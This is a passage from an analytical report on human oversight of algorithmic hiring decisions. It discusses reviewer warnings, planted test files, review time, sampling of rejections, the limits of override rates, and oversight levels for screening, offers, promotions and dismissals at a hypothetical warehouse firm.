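Adding a warning takes almost no effort. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of warning on 93 people in Austria, most of them psychology students. Participants used a dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants, first for head of marketing and then for manager of a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes for each selection.

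The researchers had built three errors into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister", much as the firm's software fails to recognise the Turkish degree. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

One group got basic instructions. A second was also told that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third was told that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons. Half of each group saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

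| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct picks out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct picks out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors made people check more on some measures and think more highly of their own decisions, but they did not pick detectably better applicants. Telling people that they were responsible had no clear effect except on how responsible they felt. Separate ratings did not improve their choices either.

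Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend warnings, partly because participants who checked more also picked more suitable applicants. But careful people may do both, so this does not show that making people check more would improve their choices. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because it had few participants and those with basic instructions already got more than four out of five right.

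A more specific warning might work better than "errors might occur". A recruiter who reads "The software often fails to recognise foreign degrees" knows where to look. Experiencing errors during training may also help. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had done so relied on the system less afterwards. Green cautions that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

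### Planting test cases

The firm can measure its reviewers by secretly mixing in files for which it knows the right answer. For example, it could invent 100 applicants whose degrees the model has misread and 100 whom the model has assessed correctly. The firm can then calculate the recruiters' hit rate and false alarm rate from their decisions on the two groups, without waiting a year to see which hires do the job well.

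No experiment has yet shown how much planted files improve the review of real applicants. The best evidence that they reveal something useful comes from software. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 attempts at programming tasks in which an AI agent's work contained a hidden defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would show a balance other than zero. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 of the attempts, and they sometimes missed it even then. They did better in the second round, so practice may help.

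Reading 200 planted files takes 20 hours at six minutes each, and someone has to write them first. With 100 planted errors, a measured hit rate of 40% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the firm can use the test to assess the team but not each of ten recruiters. The test also covers only errors that the firm thought of. It works better for facts, such as whether a degree was misread, than for potential, such as whether someone would make a good supervisor, because questions about potential often have no right answer. The firm must also keep the invented applicants out of the ranking, where they could take a real person's place.

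*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts experimental tests of human oversight with checklists, which show only whether safeguards exist. Tests give direct evidence of whether reviewers correct bad outputs, but they require expertise in running experiments, which a small employer may not have.

### Giving reviewers time and freedom to disagree

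Barot found that people follow an algorithm closely when they have very little time, which suggests setting a minimum time per file, though it is unclear how long that should be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many more errors a reviewer catches with extra checks, though its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, looking for wrong figures in short financial briefs. The model caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine, with each extra check adding less than the one before. If recruiters are similar, the firm might gain more by checking one important fact in every file than by checking everything in a few. A pilot using files with planted errors could show whether recruiters catch nearly as many in three minutes as in six.

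*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which also concerns software, proposes that reviewers get more time than a competent person needs for the task, and that managers compare this allowance with the time reviewers take. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding a system's decision should not harm anyone's career. A recruiter whose bonus depends on files per hour loses money whenever they take the time to disagree carefully.

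Some organisations make reviewers write down why they overrode a model. Allegheny County also requires a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still have to evaluate. Writing down reasons could make reviewers think, and the organisation would learn where its model fails. But Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after an override may accept an output even when they think it is wrong.

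The firm could remove this deterrent by asking for reasons just as often when recruiters agree with the model. If recruiters override 500 results and the firm also picks 500 agreements at random, writing a one-minute note on each of the 1,000 decisions would take about 17 hours in total.

### Checking rejections and hearing appeals

Nobody at the firm would normally open the files of applicants who score 0.05. Checking a random sample is the simplest way to find errors in those files. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly recommends that companies whose AI systems do research take random samples of the work and record which defects people found during review and which were found only later.

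Suppose 4% of the firm's rejections involve a misread qualification and recruiters notice 40% of these when they read the file. If they read a sample of 100 files, which takes ten hours, they have an 80% chance of noticing the problem at least once. With 300 files and 30 hours, the chance is over 99%. The firm can then search for everyone with a foreign qualification and reassess them. These estimates come from statistics rather than an experiment in hiring, and the method works only for fairly common faults, so recruiters would probably miss an error that affects three applicants.

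Applicants can find rare errors themselves if the rejection letter lists the facts the firm recorded about them. Green objects that appeals burden people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but they take little time, about 20 hours on the earlier estimate.

A fresh reviewer, who sees neither the score nor the first recruiter's verdict, has no earlier decision to defend. No one has tested whether fresh reviewers correct more mistakes in hiring.

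### Why override rates are not enough

Employers often count overrides because the software already records them. Regulators have encouraged this practice. Green notes that European and British guidance treats overly frequent agreement between the reviewer and the system as a sign that the decision is really automated.

But teams with the same override rate can get very different results (see the section on error rates). Suppose a model makes 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and three teams of recruiters each override 1,200 of those decisions.

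| Team | Mistakes corrected | Correct results overturned | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0 | 12% | 8% |
| B | 800 | 400 | 12% | 16% |
| C | 240 | 960 | 12% | 27.2% |

Team A removes most of the model's mistakes. Team C overrides at random and raises the error rate well above the model's own 20%. A manager who looked only at override rates would think the three teams were equally good.

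Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. A fall from 12% to 6% might mean that recruiters have stopped paying attention or that the vendor has improved the model. If the firm sets a target of 12%, recruiters can meet it by overturning results they have no reason to doubt.

Overrides can also add bias. Green cites studies of US courts in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white ones with the same risk score. Those judges were not simply approving the algorithm's recommendations, but they made the results less fair.

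An override rate is informative at the extremes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. The upper limit, explained earlier, is twice the model's error rate. In between, the firm needs planted cases to tell team A from team C. It should also compare overrides between groups of applicants.

### Five decisions at the warehouse firm

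The firm can now set a level for each kind of decision. Suppose it still uses the opaque tree ensemble for screening and has similar models for its other decisions. The volumes and reviewer skill percentages in this table are invented, and a real firm would have to measure its own.

| Decision | Stakes | Reversibility | Volume | Opacity | Measured reviewer skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | One lost chance among several employers | Easy until interviews begin | 10,000 applicants | High | Recruiters correct 40% of errors and overturn 5% of correct results |
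| Shortlisting | A good chance of a job | Easy until the posts are filled | 600 applicants | High for the ranking, low for the CVs | Recruiters correct 55% of errors if they judge first |
| Offer | A job | Hard once someone else has signed | 400 interviewees | Low, since interviewers hear the answers | Interviewers rate answers well but weigh them inconsistently |
| Promotion | Years of higher pay | Partial, at the next round | 40 candidates | High, with a model trained on past promotions | Managers know the work but predict success no better than a formula |
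| Dismissal | A person's whole income | Rarely complete | 10 employees a year | High | Managers get 5% of test cases wrong when they have the employee's account |

These features lead to different settings on the five dimensions of involvement.

| Decision | Share of cases people see | When | Information and time | Authority | Influence on design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000 referred files and 300 random rejections | Before rejections go out | CV first, then score; six minutes | Pass an applicant or stop the whole batch | Recruiters and workers' representatives approve the example employees and the tests |
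| Shortlisting | All | Before they see the ranking | CV and cover letter; six minutes | Choose whom to interview, with a second recruiter for disagreements | Recruiters write the rating form |
| Offer | All | During and after the interview | Full file and interview; 45 minutes | Correct any fact, but depart from the formula only for a stated reason | Managers set the weights beforehand |
| Promotion | All | Before they see the score | Work record and the employee's comments; one hour | Make the decision, using the score only as a prompt to look again | Managers and staff agree the criteria |
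| Dismissal | All | From the start | Evidence and a meeting with the employee; several hours | Make the decision without a score | The firm rules out scoring |

Volume matters most in screening. Reviewing the 1,300 files takes 130 hours, appeals take about 20 and planted cases another 20, for a total of 170 hours instead of 1,000. The referral rule from the section on error rates selects 1,000 of the files, and the random sample covers the confident mistakes that the rule misses. Most rejections would still be automated, so this arrangement would suit a British firm better than one in the EU.

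For job offers, people gather the evidence and a formula combines it, because each did best at that task in the studies of selection. The manager can still depart from the formula for a plain fact, such as an expired licence.

Promotion and dismissal involve so few people that a model saves little time, while a mistake can cost someone years of pay. The firm also has too few cases to check the results for discrimination, so an opaque score should not determine the outcome. Software could still report a fact, such as five missed shifts, as long as a manager checks it and asks the employee what happened.

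### If a checklist replaces the opaque model

With the five-item checklist, recruiters could check far more files during screening. Suppose 3,000 rejected applicants scored zero for "qualification". Comparing that one item with the CV takes about a minute, so recruiters could check all 3,000 in 50 hours and would probably find most of the misread degrees. With the tree ensemble, they would have to read the same files in full, which would take 300 hours.

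The recruiters should also have more influence over the design of the scoring and less discretion over single scores. They could correct any wrong fact immediately, but not give one applicant extra points because the weights seem unfair. The employees at Tapestry who overruled a simple formula too readily show the danger of allowing such exceptions. A recruiter who thinks 3 points is too much for a qualification should be able to propose a new weight for everyone.

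For promotions, the firm could show candidates their points and let them dispute any item before the decision. The checklist could then count toward the decision rather than only prompting people to look again. Shortlisting and offers would change less, since people already read those files and conduct the interviews. For dismissals, a checklist could help a manager record the reasons, but the manager should still hear the employee and make the decision.

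The checklist might be less accurate than the tree ensemble, but better review might make up for the difference. Suppose the ensemble is wrong 20% of the time and the checklist 22%, and recruiters review every file. With the ensemble, they correct 40% of errors and overturn 5% of correct results, which leaves an error rate of 16%. If the checklist's clearer reasons let them correct 60% of its errors, and they still overturn 5% of correct results, the rate falls to 12.7%. But if those reasons also lead them to overturn 10% of correct results, the rate is 16.6%, slightly worse than with the opaque ensemble. The firm can find out which outcome to expect by giving recruiters the same planted files with each model.
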